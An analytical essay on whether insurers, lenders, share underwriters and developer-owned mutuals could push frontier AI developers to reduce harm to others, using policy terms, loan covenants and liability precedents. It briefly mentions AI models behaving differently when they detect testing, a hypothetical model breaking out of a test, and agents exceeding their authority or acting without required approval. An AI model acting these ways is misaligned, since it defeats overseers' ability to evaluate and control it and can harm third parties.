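Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the airline in the example told its insurer that the chatbot answered questions and then let the chatbot issue refunds, the insurer might refuse to pay for a mistaken refund. An update to the underlying model could cause a similar dispute.

Other policies exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those the policyholder cannot explain. An insurer that reads this clause strictly could refuse almost any claim involving a frontier model, because nobody can fully explain why such a model gives a particular answer.

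According to aicentral, the insurer QBE offers cover for fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only to clients that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. This rewards good governance, though clients that follow the rules should also have fewer fines to claim for.

After a loss, the policyholder has to show what happened, that the policy covers it and how much it cost. If an airline's chatbot invented a discount, the airline could produce the conversation and a record of the refund. Under a policy like Munich Re's, the insurer and the policyholder could compare the model's measured accuracy with the agreed figure.

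AI's part in a loss can be hard to identify or separate from other causes, according to IT-Online's summary of a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. Insurers may then record the loss under an older category such as cyber, crime or product liability.

An insurer that studied only claims on AI policies would miss AI-related losses claimed under other policies. For example, the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer after a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. Aicentral lists this with losses in which an AI system created a liability for the company using it. But Arup was the victim of a fraud, so it would more naturally claim under a crime policy.

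### What can frontier developers buy?

The same steps are much harder to apply to a developer than to a business with one agent.

| Step | Business that uses an AI agent | Developer of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | One agent with a known job and a list of tools | A model that customers use for purposes the developer can't list |
| Test it | Simulated conversations and attacks | The same, plus tests for rare dangers that few people know how to run |
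| Estimate how often it fails | Mainly from test results | For the largest losses, mainly from expert judgement |
| Estimate the cost | Refunds, leaked data, a customer's lawsuit | Anything from a copyright claim to damage across several industries |
| Set conditions | Keep to the declared model, tools and purpose | Conditions that still make sense after the model changes |
| Prove the loss | Records of what the agent did | Evidence about the model, the business that deployed it and the person who used it |

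George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that such cover for these liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he may overstate the demand. His account is hard to reconcile with Trout's view that developers have little reason to buy catastrophe cover, unless they want the cover mainly for the more ordinary claims they expect.

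OpenAI's reported cover is far below that scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that sources dispute the figure.

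If a developer pays its own claims, known as self-insurance, no outside insurer examines its models.

Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that its existing insurance may not be enough for claims arising from misuse of its models, the models' own behaviour or their use in high-risk settings. It also said it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the main passages.

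According to the prospectus, any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Expertise matters as much as capital, because an insurer that cannot judge the risk cannot reward a developer for reducing it.

A company also has a legal reason to emphasize risks in its prospectus, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk it disclosed. The warnings therefore do not prove that insurers have refused Anthropic any particular policy.

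Anthropic's copyright settlement is firmer evidence of a gap in its insurance coverage. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers adds that the prospectus discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, as well as uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. These indemnities move losses from many companies to Anthropic, so its insurer would have to consider how Anthropic's customers and partners use its models.

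### How much AI cover has nobody examined?

Munich Re and AIUC both advertise coverage limits of up to $50 million. A single lawsuit can seek more than that. aicentral reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-written search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued it.

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is under silent cover rather than specialist policies, according to Hindustan Times. Silent cover arises when an ordinary policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. If the airline in the example already had a liability policy without an AI exclusion, that policy might pay for some of the chatbot's mistakes even though the insurer had never tested the chatbot.

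The 90% estimate is a share of the AI risk that insurance covers, not of all AI risk. It suggests that specialist tests apply to only a small part of the market. A business with silent cover also gets no reward for making its AI safer, because its premium stays the same.

Insurers can end silent cover by asking about AI and charging for the risk, or by excluding it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to aicentral, one exclusion applies to both physical harm and claims such as defamation, and another applies only to claims such as defamation. Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

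Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions by mid-2026, an average of about 48 per state. The count does not show how many customers have lost cover, because one insurer may file an exclusion in many states and never use it. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to introduce its exclusions immediately.

Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of AI exclusions so far as limited, and advises companies to worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI. A clause that excludes data breaches could also exclude a breach caused by an AI agent.

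A few words can determine how much coverage an exclusion removes. Suppose a company uses AI to draft an instruction manual, an employee edits it badly, and a customer is hurt. An exclusion of claims "for" AI output might not apply, because the employee made the mistake, but an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI output is more likely to apply, because AI wrote the first draft.

### Why are insurers holding back?

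Insurers have little experience with AI claims. Allianz is tracking some worth millions of euros, including accidents blamed on faulty safety systems in vehicles. It thinks such cases could cost the insurance industry about $100 million, but AI would still not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers.

AI incidents are increasing too quickly for settled claims to reflect the rise. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, according to the Allianz report. US shareholders filed 22 AI-related lawsuits between January and August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. Many of these lawsuits accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI can do, so they would not help an insurer estimate how often an agent will hack a website.

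The law is also unsettled. A 1996 US law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect AI companies to the same extent, because their systems help to create the content. This uncertainty makes a given accident more expensive to insure against. Even if an insurer knows exactly how often accidents happen, its estimate of claims varies by a factor of six if courts might hold the developer responsible in anywhere from 10% to 60% of cases.

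Insurers' hardest problem is that many clients depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. Its claims average $10 million a year. If the clients' accidents are independent, the insurer needs $40 million to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200. If all 100 use the same model, and a fault in it would cause all their claims at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion to meet the same standard.

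The insurer has to earn a return on that extra capital, so it must charge more, even though no client has become more dangerous. Testing each client's agent would not help much if the fault lies in the shared model. The insurer would do better to examine the model itself, but its clients usually can't give it access to the developer's systems.

Insurers worry less about a large loss at a single company. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million, aicentral reports.

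According to Homeland Security Newswire, the St. Gallen economist Martin Eling advises insurers to sell narrow cover with low limits, base prices on hypothetical scenarios, and examine clients' testing, human oversight and governance. This is prudent for an insurer with little data, but lower limits also give it less reason to pay for the examination Eling recommends.

### Are insurers coming back?

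Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and Marsh will advise clients to use another insurer if theirs insists on it. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so its opposition is unsurprising, but insurers have a commercial reason to take it seriously because Marsh can move a lot of business to their competitors.

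If Marsh succeeds only in keeping AI inside ordinary policies, insurers may continue to cover it without examining it. The public would gain more from policies that name AI and set conditions for covering it.

Several such policies have appeared. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched one in March 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers injuries from physical systems that AI controls, damage caused by AI-written instructions (such as an installation guide that causes a flood), and some claims over advertising.

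Cowbell will offer US businesses of similar size a policy for AI agents from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. The policy covers agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data or produce unsafe output. It also covers some of the policyholder's own costs, such as the bill when a faulty agent uses far more computing than intended.

Insurance against hacking developed in a similar way. Ordinary policies at first covered hacking without mentioning it, then insurers excluded it, and a specialist market grew up to cover it separately. AI insurance may develop the same way, but policies for small businesses do little to fill the gap in frontier developers' cover. Insurers are also competing to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls the market's "biggest ever opportunity". They can insure a data centre against fire and flood, as they would any other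 building, without judging what the models inside might do.

### Has an insurer ever changed a frontier model's release?

No public evidence shows that an insurer's review has delayed, restricted or otherwise changed the release of a frontier model. The known certificates and policies mostly apply to products such as voice agents, which a company can fix without changing the model they run on.

Insurers sell the largest AI companies some specialist policies, which serve partly to reassure regulators and investors. Hindustan Times reports that even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed a risk and is willing to cover it. But an insurer with little to lose may have assessed the risk only lightly.

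If a policy has a $50 million limit, halving a 1% yearly chance of a full claim would save the insurer an average of $250,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues guess that even a basic audit of a frontier system would cost more than that, at least $300,000. Losing the policy would also matter little to the developer. The $50 million limit is about 0.04% of the funds that thezvi says Anthropic has on hand, so Anthropic could decline an insurer's conditions and release the model uninsured.

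Directors' and officers' insurance may give insurers more influence, because executives' personal money is at stake. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny a claim under such a policy because staff had reported a safety problem internally. An executive who had seen the report would then have a personal reason to delay the release until someone fixed the problem. As with audits, though, executives would also have a reason to avoid having such warnings written down.

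Insurers may already have persuaded a developer to change something without the public knowing, since neither side normally publishes its negotiations. To show this, an insurer would have to disclose what it asked for, when it asked, and what the developer had planned to release before the request.

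## Would lenders and investors check for harm to others?

Lenders put far more money at risk in frontier AI than insurers do. In September 2026, banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). That is 300 times the $50 million limit that Munich Re and AIUC advertise for AI insurance. Lenders with that much to lose have a good reason to examine a borrower, but mainly to find out whether it will repay them.

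### What a lender checks before it pays

A bank estimates whether the borrower's income will cover the interest and repayments. It values the collateral, which is property it can take and sell if the borrower stops paying. It also asks which lawsuits or regulations could drain the borrower's money, and whether insurance would cover a large claim. National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026) advises lenders to AI companies to check how the borrower trains its models, whether it obtained its data legally and whether it knows of any misuse.

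Lenders check more closely in project finance, where a loan pays for one project, such as a power station or data centre, and the project's income repays it. Bankers can rarely judge a cooling system themselves, so they appoint an independent engineer. The engineer reviews the design, budget and timetable before the banks commit, then visits the site during construction. The banks typically release each instalment only after the engineer certifies the work so far. The borrower usually pays the engineer's fee, but the lenders choose the engineer, so the borrower can't pick a lenient one as Gujarat's factories could.

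A loan contract also contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave while it owes money. The borrower may promise to limit its other debts, stay insured or report lawsuits promptly. If it breaks a covenant, the lender can usually withhold further money or demand early repayment. Withholding money is more useful for preventing accidents because it pressures the borrower without necessarily bankrupting it.

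Banks could use the same method for AI. If a developer borrowed $2 billion in four instalments to train and launch a model, the lenders could appoint an evaluator and withhold the last $500 million until the evaluator confirmed that the safeguards resisted attack. This would work only if the developer needed the money, and a company with $131 billion on hand, as thezvi estimates for Anthropic, could do without it.

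### Who loses when the borrower causes an accident?

The invented company described earlier has $1 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. If it also owes a bank $400 million, then after an accident the bank and the victims together claim $5.4 billion against its $1 billion. If the bank has no collateral and everyone gets the same share of what they are owed, the bank recovers $74 million and loses $326 million. Its average loss is about $3.3 million a year, while the average harm to the victims is $50 million a year.

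If the bank holds $400 million of chips as collateral, it sells them and loses nothing, and the victims get $600 million instead of $926 million. The collateral moves the bank's $326 million loss to the victims, so the bank no longer has a reason to check for accident risk.

Some of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips protects lenders in a similar way. A separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The Business Times reports that the first of these deals raised $35 billion, most of it with support from the chip company Broadcom. Only about $4.4 billion of the debt exposed investors to Anthropic's credit risk, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. Investors in that part earn 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the rest.

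Chips are imperfect collateral because they would lose value if an accident led governments to restrict all frontier models and demand for chips fell. But a lender can't prevent this by checking one developer when a competitor might cause the accident.

Banks can also pass some of their risk to insurers. In a typical deal, a bank transfers 20% to 50% of a loan's risk and keeps the rest, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. The insurers have a reason to check the borrower, but they cover only repayment of the loan, so they owe nothing to people the borrower harms.

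Shareholders have more to gain than lenders from taking risks. Suppose a company owes its bank $1 billion. If it tests its model for another three months, the company will certainly be worth $2 billion. If it releases the model now, the company has a 60% chance of being worth $3 billion and a 40% chance of being worth nothing.

| Decision | Average value of the company | Bank's average share | Shareholders' average share |
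|---|---|---|---|
| Test for three more months | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Release now | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

The shareholders do better on average from an immediate release, even though it makes the company less valuable. The bank prefers more testing because it gets at most $1 billion however well the model sells, but like the shareholders, it hasn't counted the harm to outsiders.

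Some lenders also hope to become shareholders. Anthropic's $6.2 billion of debt in June 2026 consisted of notes that Amazon could convert into shares, and Anthropic can borrow another $77 billion through such notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. A lender who expects to convert has a shareholder's reasons to accept risk. And as thezvi points out, Anthropic's bonds would perform the same as its shares if AI killed everyone.

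Shareholders who want more caution may not be able to insist on it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A pension fund might worry about harm to the thousands of other companies it owns shares in, but it couldn't outvote the founders.

### What happened when lenders faced clean-up costs

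Lawmakers could give lenders a stake in preventing harm to strangers by making them liable for it. US environmental law came close to doing this. Under the 1980 Superfund law, the owner or operator of a polluted site can owe the full cost of cleaning it up even if it wasn't careless. But the law exempts lenders who hold the site as collateral, provided they don't participate in managing it.

In 1976 Fleet Factors, a finance company, began advancing money to Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia, with the factory as collateral. Fleet stopped the advances in early 1981 because the printer's debt exceeded what Fleet thought the printer could collect from its customers. Fleet withheld the money to protect itself, not to make the printer deal with its chemicals. The printer closed, and in 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads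 of material containing asbestos. The agency spent nearly $400,000 on the site, and the government sued Fleet.

In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a lender could be liable if its role in the borrower's management was broad enough to suggest that it could affect waste disposal "if it so chose". The government alleged that Fleet, which had lent to a printing company, decided when to ship goods and lay off workers after the company's factory closed. There was also evidence that Fleet had stopped the company from selling several barrels of chemicals. The court sent the case back for trial without finding Fleet liable.

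Judge Kravitch expected the ruling to make lenders inspect a borrower's waste systems and charge careless borrowers more. Critics feared that lenders would refuse to lend, or would avoid involvement in borrowers' businesses so that nobody could accuse them of having influence. She called these concerns "unfounded" and said lenders could still monitor any part of a borrower's business. But a cautious lender might reasonably have been unsure at what point monitoring would count as influence.

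Bankers lobbied for protection, and in 1992 the EPA issued a rule that provided it. An appeal court struck the rule down two years later, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Congress Provides Relief to Lenders and Fiduciaries From Environmental Cleanup Liability* (1996). Congress then passed the *Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act of 1996*. Under this law, a lender loses its exemption only if it actually takes part in management. It can inspect a site or require a clean-up without becoming liable, which removes that reason not to check for harm but also means it has less to lose if it doesn't check.

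### Can liability make a borrower less careful?

Pitchford's *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) presents a model in which making lenders more liable can cause more accidents. A lender that may have to compensate victims charges the borrower more, which leaves the borrower with less profit to protect. The borrower may then take less care.

An invented example shows how this could happen. An owner with no other assets borrows $50 million from a bank for a project that will earn $100 million if there is no accident. An accident would wipe out the earnings and cause $200 million of harm to others. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% through extra work that it would pay $2 million to avoid, but the bank can't see whether it does the work. The bank sets the repayment to break even on average.

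| Bank's liability after an accident | Repayment the bank requires | Owner's average gain from the extra work | Does the owner do it? | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $52.6 million | $2.4 million | Yes | 5% |
| $100 million | $57.9 million | $2.1 million | Yes | 5% |
| $200 million | $77.8 million | $1.1 million | No | 10% |

In the last row, the bank asks for so much that the owner has little left to lose in an accident. Even if the bank assumed that the owner would do the extra work, the bank would need $63.2 million. The owner would then gain only $1.8 million from work that cost it $2 million. Partial liability does better here because it gives the victims $100 million and the owner still takes care. Pitchford also finds that partial liability works best in his model, as does an equivalent rule that makes owners put in a minimum amount of their own money.

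Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, show that full liability works if the bank can observe everything the borrower does. In the example, the extra work would save the bank at least $10 million on average, so the bank would insist on it. If the bank can't observe the borrower's precautions, full liability stops too many projects and still leads to too little care. Partial liability can help, but sometimes the liability needed to make the borrower careful is so high that the bank won't lend.

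A lender to an AI developer is much more like the bank that can't see what precautions its borrower takes. An independent evaluator would therefore make lender liability more likely to work, because the lender could make the loan conditional on precautions that the evaluator had checked.

In a reply to comments on his article, Pitchford (2001) accepts that the danger he describes is also smaller when creditors are wealthy and have bargaining power. Banks probably have little bargaining power over the richest developers, which can sell shares or borrow from suppliers instead.

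*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) uses US Census data to study how borrowers behaved after the 1996 law reduced lenders' exposure. Companies polluted more on their own sites, invested less in pollution control and committed 17.54% more environmental violations. The effects were stronger at companies close to bankruptcy or with high environmental risks.

So lenders' liability seems to have made borrowers more careful, at least at its pre-1996 level. Other changes in the late 1990s could explain part of the result, but only if they mainly affected the companies whose lenders gained protection. The result also may not carry over to AI. A lender can hire a consultant to take soil samples, but even METR struggled to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Pollution also damages the land that serves as the lender's collateral, whereas a dangerous model doesn't damage the chips it runs on.

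### What do lenders to AI developers ask for in 2026?

No 2026 loan to a frontier developer is publicly known to depend on an AI safety review. This is weak evidence that no such loan exists, because press reports usually cover only a loan's main terms.

The reported terms of Anthropic's $15 billion credit facility depend on its credit rating. The Business Times reports that the interest rate would be 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark, depending on which investment-grade rating Anthropic held. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, moving from the lowest investment-grade rating to the highest would save it $75 million a year. The banks would also release the collateral if two of the three main agencies rated the company investment grade.

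A serious accident could lower Anthropic's credit rating, so the company has some financial reason to prevent one. But bond investors' reported worries are about its spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) quotes a fund manager who asks how to price the debt of a company that has committed to spending that much.

Lawyers have suggested loan terms that come closer to a safety check. National Law Review says lenders might require AI borrowers to maintain reasonable governance and risk controls and to report serious model failures, but that such terms are unlikely to become standard soon. A borrower could also satisfy a vague promise of "reasonable" governance with a well-written policy. It would be harder to fake compliance with a promise to let the lenders' evaluator test each new model.

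Some AI clauses that borrowers are negotiating would weaken lenders' control. Legal 500's *Acts Of God, Acts Of AI* (2026) describes a €470 million loan that lets the borrower delay the consequences of certain missed payments if AI disrupts its business.

### What must banks check before they sell shares?

Banks that underwrite a share offering buy the shares from the company, or promise to, and sell them to investors. Under US securities law, buyers can sue these banks without having to prove fraud if the prospectus contained an important false statement or omission. A bank can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the prospectus. This investigation is called due diligence.

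Each bank's liability is limited to the total price of the shares it underwrote. Anthropic's November 2026 offering raised $81.3 billion and had 22 underwriters, so the average limit would be about $3.7 billion per bank.

Suppose a prospectus said that an outside evaluator tests every model before release. The banks could ask for a list of models, the evaluator's reports and the dates of the tests. They could also interview the evaluator without the developer present. If they found that the evaluator had not tested one of the models before release, they could refuse to sell the shares unless the developer corrected the prospectus.

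But the developer could correct the prospectus without testing the model. Due diligence checks whether investors know about a danger, so a company can satisfy it by disclosing the danger. Anthropic's draft prospectus said that models' awareness of tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An underwriter might check that this warning is accurate and complete, then sell the shares.

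A company can also disclose less for an underwriter to check. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week. An underwriter could check that figure against Anthropic's records, but the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending.

The underwriters also have a reason to want the offering to go ahead, since they earn fees from selling the shares. Morgan Stanley jointly led Anthropic's offering and arranged its credit facility. It was also one of two banks lobbying rating agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings, according to a Financial Times report cited in GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*.

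Securities law already provides for an independent reviewer. The banks can rely on accounts that an accountant has certified for the prospectus, unless they have reason to doubt them, and the accountant shares the liability to investors. An AI evaluator could certify specific safety claims on the same terms. This would give investors a better check than bankers could perform, though a small evaluator might refuse to take on the liability. Someone hurt by the model still couldn't use this law to sue the evaluator or the banks unless they had also bought the shares.

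## Who would check for disasters too large to insure?

Lenders, underwriters and insurers can each lose only a limited amount, so none has a financial reason to distinguish a very large disaster from an even larger one. An insurer's losses usually stop at the policy limit, or sooner if it runs out of capital.

Suppose an insurer with $3 billion of capital and no reinsurance sells $500 million policies to 20 businesses that all use the same AI model, promising $10 billion in total. If a fault in the model leads every business to claim in full, the insurer pays $3 billion and fails, leaving $7 billion unpaid. A review that cut the yearly chance of this from 1% to 0.5% would prevent an average of $50 million a year in claims, but would save the insurer only $15 million. The insurer is judgment-proof too, so a law that raised its policy limits wouldn't make it more careful unless it also had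 to hold more capital.

An insurer's capital may shrink just when the insurer needs it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a collapse of confidence in AI would reduce the value of insurers' investments, even at insurers with no AI clients. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, and almost none above that.

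### Where does the $100 billion figure come from?

AIUC published that study in July 2026. Its 37 listed authors include four AIUC staff, one researcher each from Anthropic and OpenAI, employees of the insurer QBE and the broker Aon, and Weil. Apart from Trout, they do not necessarily endorse every claim, and none of them speaks for an employer.

The study warns that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* presents the $100 billion as AIUC's estimate. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* more accurately calls it a scenario, not a forecast. The study introduces the figure as an assumption, without calculating the damage from what a model might do or giving a probability.

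To support its claim that losses could reach trillions of dollars, the study cites two stress tests by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, one about a "logic bomb" (malicious code that lies dormant in software) and one about a cyberattack on the US power grid. It also cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, which support the claim less well. By the study's figures, the deaths and destroyed property cost $56 billion in 2026 money, and the total with lost output was about $150 billion, less than three times as much. In the AI scenario, the total would have to be more than 20 times the direct damage. Trout and colleagues say the drag on the economy in 2001 could have been considerably worse without government help, but that doesn't show how much worse.

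AIUC sells audits, certificates and insurance for AI agents, so an obvious criticism is that warnings like this help its business. The insurers and brokers who contributed could gain too, and developers would benefit from any public support that made their cover cheaper. These interests are a good reason to check the figures, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. The study says that ordinary insurance, including the kind AIUC sells, cannot cover disasters of this size. But it also calls the market for insuring AI agents, where AIUC sells its products, the "proving ground" for catastrophe cover.

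### Who would pay for a $100 billion accident?

The $100 billion figure is an assumption, but it is useful for comparing the proposed remedies. Suppose there are five developers, each with $20 billion to lose, and one causes a $100 billion accident.

| Arrangement | Developer at fault | Other four developers | Taxpayers | Harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $80 billion |
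| The developer insures itself through a subsidiary (a pure captive) | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $80 billion |
| All five own an insurer (a mutual) and have each put in $5 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $60 billion |
| The law charges the other four up to $10 billion each (shared residual liability) | $20 billion | $40 billion | Nothing | $40 billion |
| The same charge, and the government pays the rest (a backstop) | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | Nothing |

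If a review would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%, it would save the other four developers a combined average of $100 million a year under the mutual and $200 million under shared liability, which would give them a reason to inspect. But the developer at fault loses $20 billion in every row, so none of these arrangements gives it more to lose. They make it more careful only if someone who would share the loss can inspect the company and act on the findings, for example by raising its premium.

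### Charging the whole industry

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed US nuclear liability since 1957. Ordinary insurance pays roughly the first $500 million after an accident. If that is not enough, the operators of all licensed reactors must together pay up to about $13 billion. Trout and colleagues assign the rest to the government, although the Act only requires Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Insurance and operator payments would cover less than 14% of a $100 billion accident.

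They credit the Act with giving insurers the confidence to cover reactors, and say it has earned the government a modest profit. The profit is weak evidence that the government charges enough, because Three Mile Island did not test the upper layers of coverage. Insurance covered the claims from that accident without a charge on other operators.

Weil suggests a similar charge on AI developers, an idea Benjamin Gil Friedman developed in a 2025 paper on shared residual liability. The developer at fault would pay what it could, and its competitors would pay a share of the rest. Weil argues that this would make more money available to pay a court judgment and give each developer a stake in how careful the others are.

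A developer is unlikely to let its competitors inspect its models, so the developers would need to appoint a neutral inspector. They might also be unable to pay. If governments suspended all frontier models after an accident, the other four developers could lose most of their income just as their contributions came due. The US nuclear charge is spread over dozens of reactors, while a handful of AI companies would each owe a much larger share. A duty to contribute $10 billion would barely deter a reckless start-up with little to lose, but it might frighten off a careful one.

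Trout and colleagues also discuss making liability strict and exclusive for some catastrophes. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and they could sue only one designated company. That company's insurer would know that it faced the claim and could spend less on arguing about blame. But cloud providers and businesses using the model might become careless if nobody could sue them. To prevent this, the designated company could keep the right to recover money from them.

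### An insurer that developers own together

Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer whose members would pay premiums based on how risky and how active they were. His main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that they could suffer large uninsured losses themselves. NEIL backed INPO, the industry's safety body, whose members inspected one another's plants and shared incident data. Operators with good results paid lower premiums.

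This is encouraging, but operators formed NEIL to cover their own losses, such as a wrecked reactor. Members can reduce those losses only by preventing accidents or limiting the damage. A mutual that covered harm to strangers could also save money by fighting the victims in court. Most American utilities also had local monopolies when they formed NEIL, so they gave up little by showing their plants to one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

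A mutual might also shield its members from scrutiny. If its inspectors found a serious flaw in the largest member's model, the others would want it fixed, but they might all prefer to keep it quiet, since a scandal could hurt the whole industry. Trout answers that no single member would control the board. But with only five members, three could agree to go easy on one another. Independent directors and a duty to send inspection reports to a regulator would make this harder.

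The mutual could also become a cartel. Its members might choose safety standards that only large companies could afford, or use their meetings to fix prices. US insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a new member. It could still charge a newcomer so much that joining was pointless. A regulator would then have to judge whether the price reflected the newcomer's risk or was meant to keep it out. Banning all cooperation would be a poor solution, because one reason to create the mutual is to prevent a race to release unsafe models.

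### Trout's narrow mandate

Developers might not form a mutual without legal pressure, and Trout's proposal to make the leading companies insure against catastrophes is partly meant to provide it. He calls this mandate "narrow, deep and restrictive". It would leave routine losses to the ordinary market, and developers could not meet it with a pure captive.

The first two rows of the table show why. A developer that moves $10 billion into its own insurance subsidiary, called a captive, has the same total amount to lose as before, and its inspectors work for it. Having to set money aside and think about the risk may help a little. But Trout expects large companies to choose captives if nobody stops them, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Smaller developers would have to go without cover or pay very high premiums.

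If developers still refused to form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to sell catastrophe cover through a joint underwriting company like American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that several insurers fund. The insurers would pay claims from their own capital, so they would have a reason to inspect. Trout expects higher premiums and more hostile relations than in a mutual, and values the idea partly as a threat. Size is a bigger problem, because the private insurance layer for a nuclear accident is still only about $500 million, or 0.5% of the AIUC scenario. Insurers who joined an AI pool unwillingly would probably contribute as little as the law allowed, which would leave them little reason to check.

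Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. An investor who buys one earns high interest but loses some or all of the principal if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the principal so that it is available to pay victims. Setting this money aside makes the cover expensive, and Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. Investors would want to examine a developer before buying, but they know much less about its models than it does, so they would still need auditors.

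Lawmakers could also use any of these schemes as an excuse to do nothing else. Trout lists this among the objections to his mandate. The objection is serious because a mandate backed by a mutual like the one in the table would leave $60 billion of a $100 billion accident uncovered, and the regulation lawmakers skipped might have prevented the accident.

### Would public support make developers careless?

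US insurers lost $32.5 billion after the 2001 attacks, and many then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Bank loans often required that cover, so major building projects stalled and airlines stopped flying. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government now shares the cost of very large claims. The act caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, so a single disaster as large as the one in the AIUC scenario would reach the cap, though Weil notes that Congress could raise it.

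Trout and colleagues call this programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A similar subsidy for AI could do more damage, because a developer decides how securely to contain its own model, while a landlord can do very little to prevent a terrorist attack.

They reply that the moral hazard already exists. The government cannot credibly promise to withhold help from victims and vital industries after a catastrophe, and developers know this. Economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. If the government explicitly promised help, it could at least charge for it and demand better security and more openness in return.

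This is a good argument for charging developers, but not for free support. Suppose the government agrees to pay whatever exceeds $60 billion, and one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $100 billion accident. The promise costs taxpayers an average of $40 million a year. If the government charges the developer that amount and lowers the charge when the risk falls, the developer gains by fixing its safeguards. If the government charges nothing, it subsidizes the developer, which may be more careless when it is certain of a rescue than when it could only hope for one. To set the right charge, officials would need to know the risk, so they would have to inspect the developer or rely on someone who had.

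The government could also help private insurers inspect. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps someone make biological weapons. They also point out that the US Treasury already has terrorism insurers model the cost of a particular attack each year, and could choose one that involves AI. The exercise would cost very little and would make insurers consider a loss they may be covering without knowing it.

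### Making developers and insurers pay before a disaster

Weil wants courts to punish developers for near misses. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. A court finds that the developer's carelessness created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm was $1 billion, so the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million. A developer with $20 billion can pay this, though it could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster. If only half of such risks led to a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $2 billion to have the same deterrent effect.

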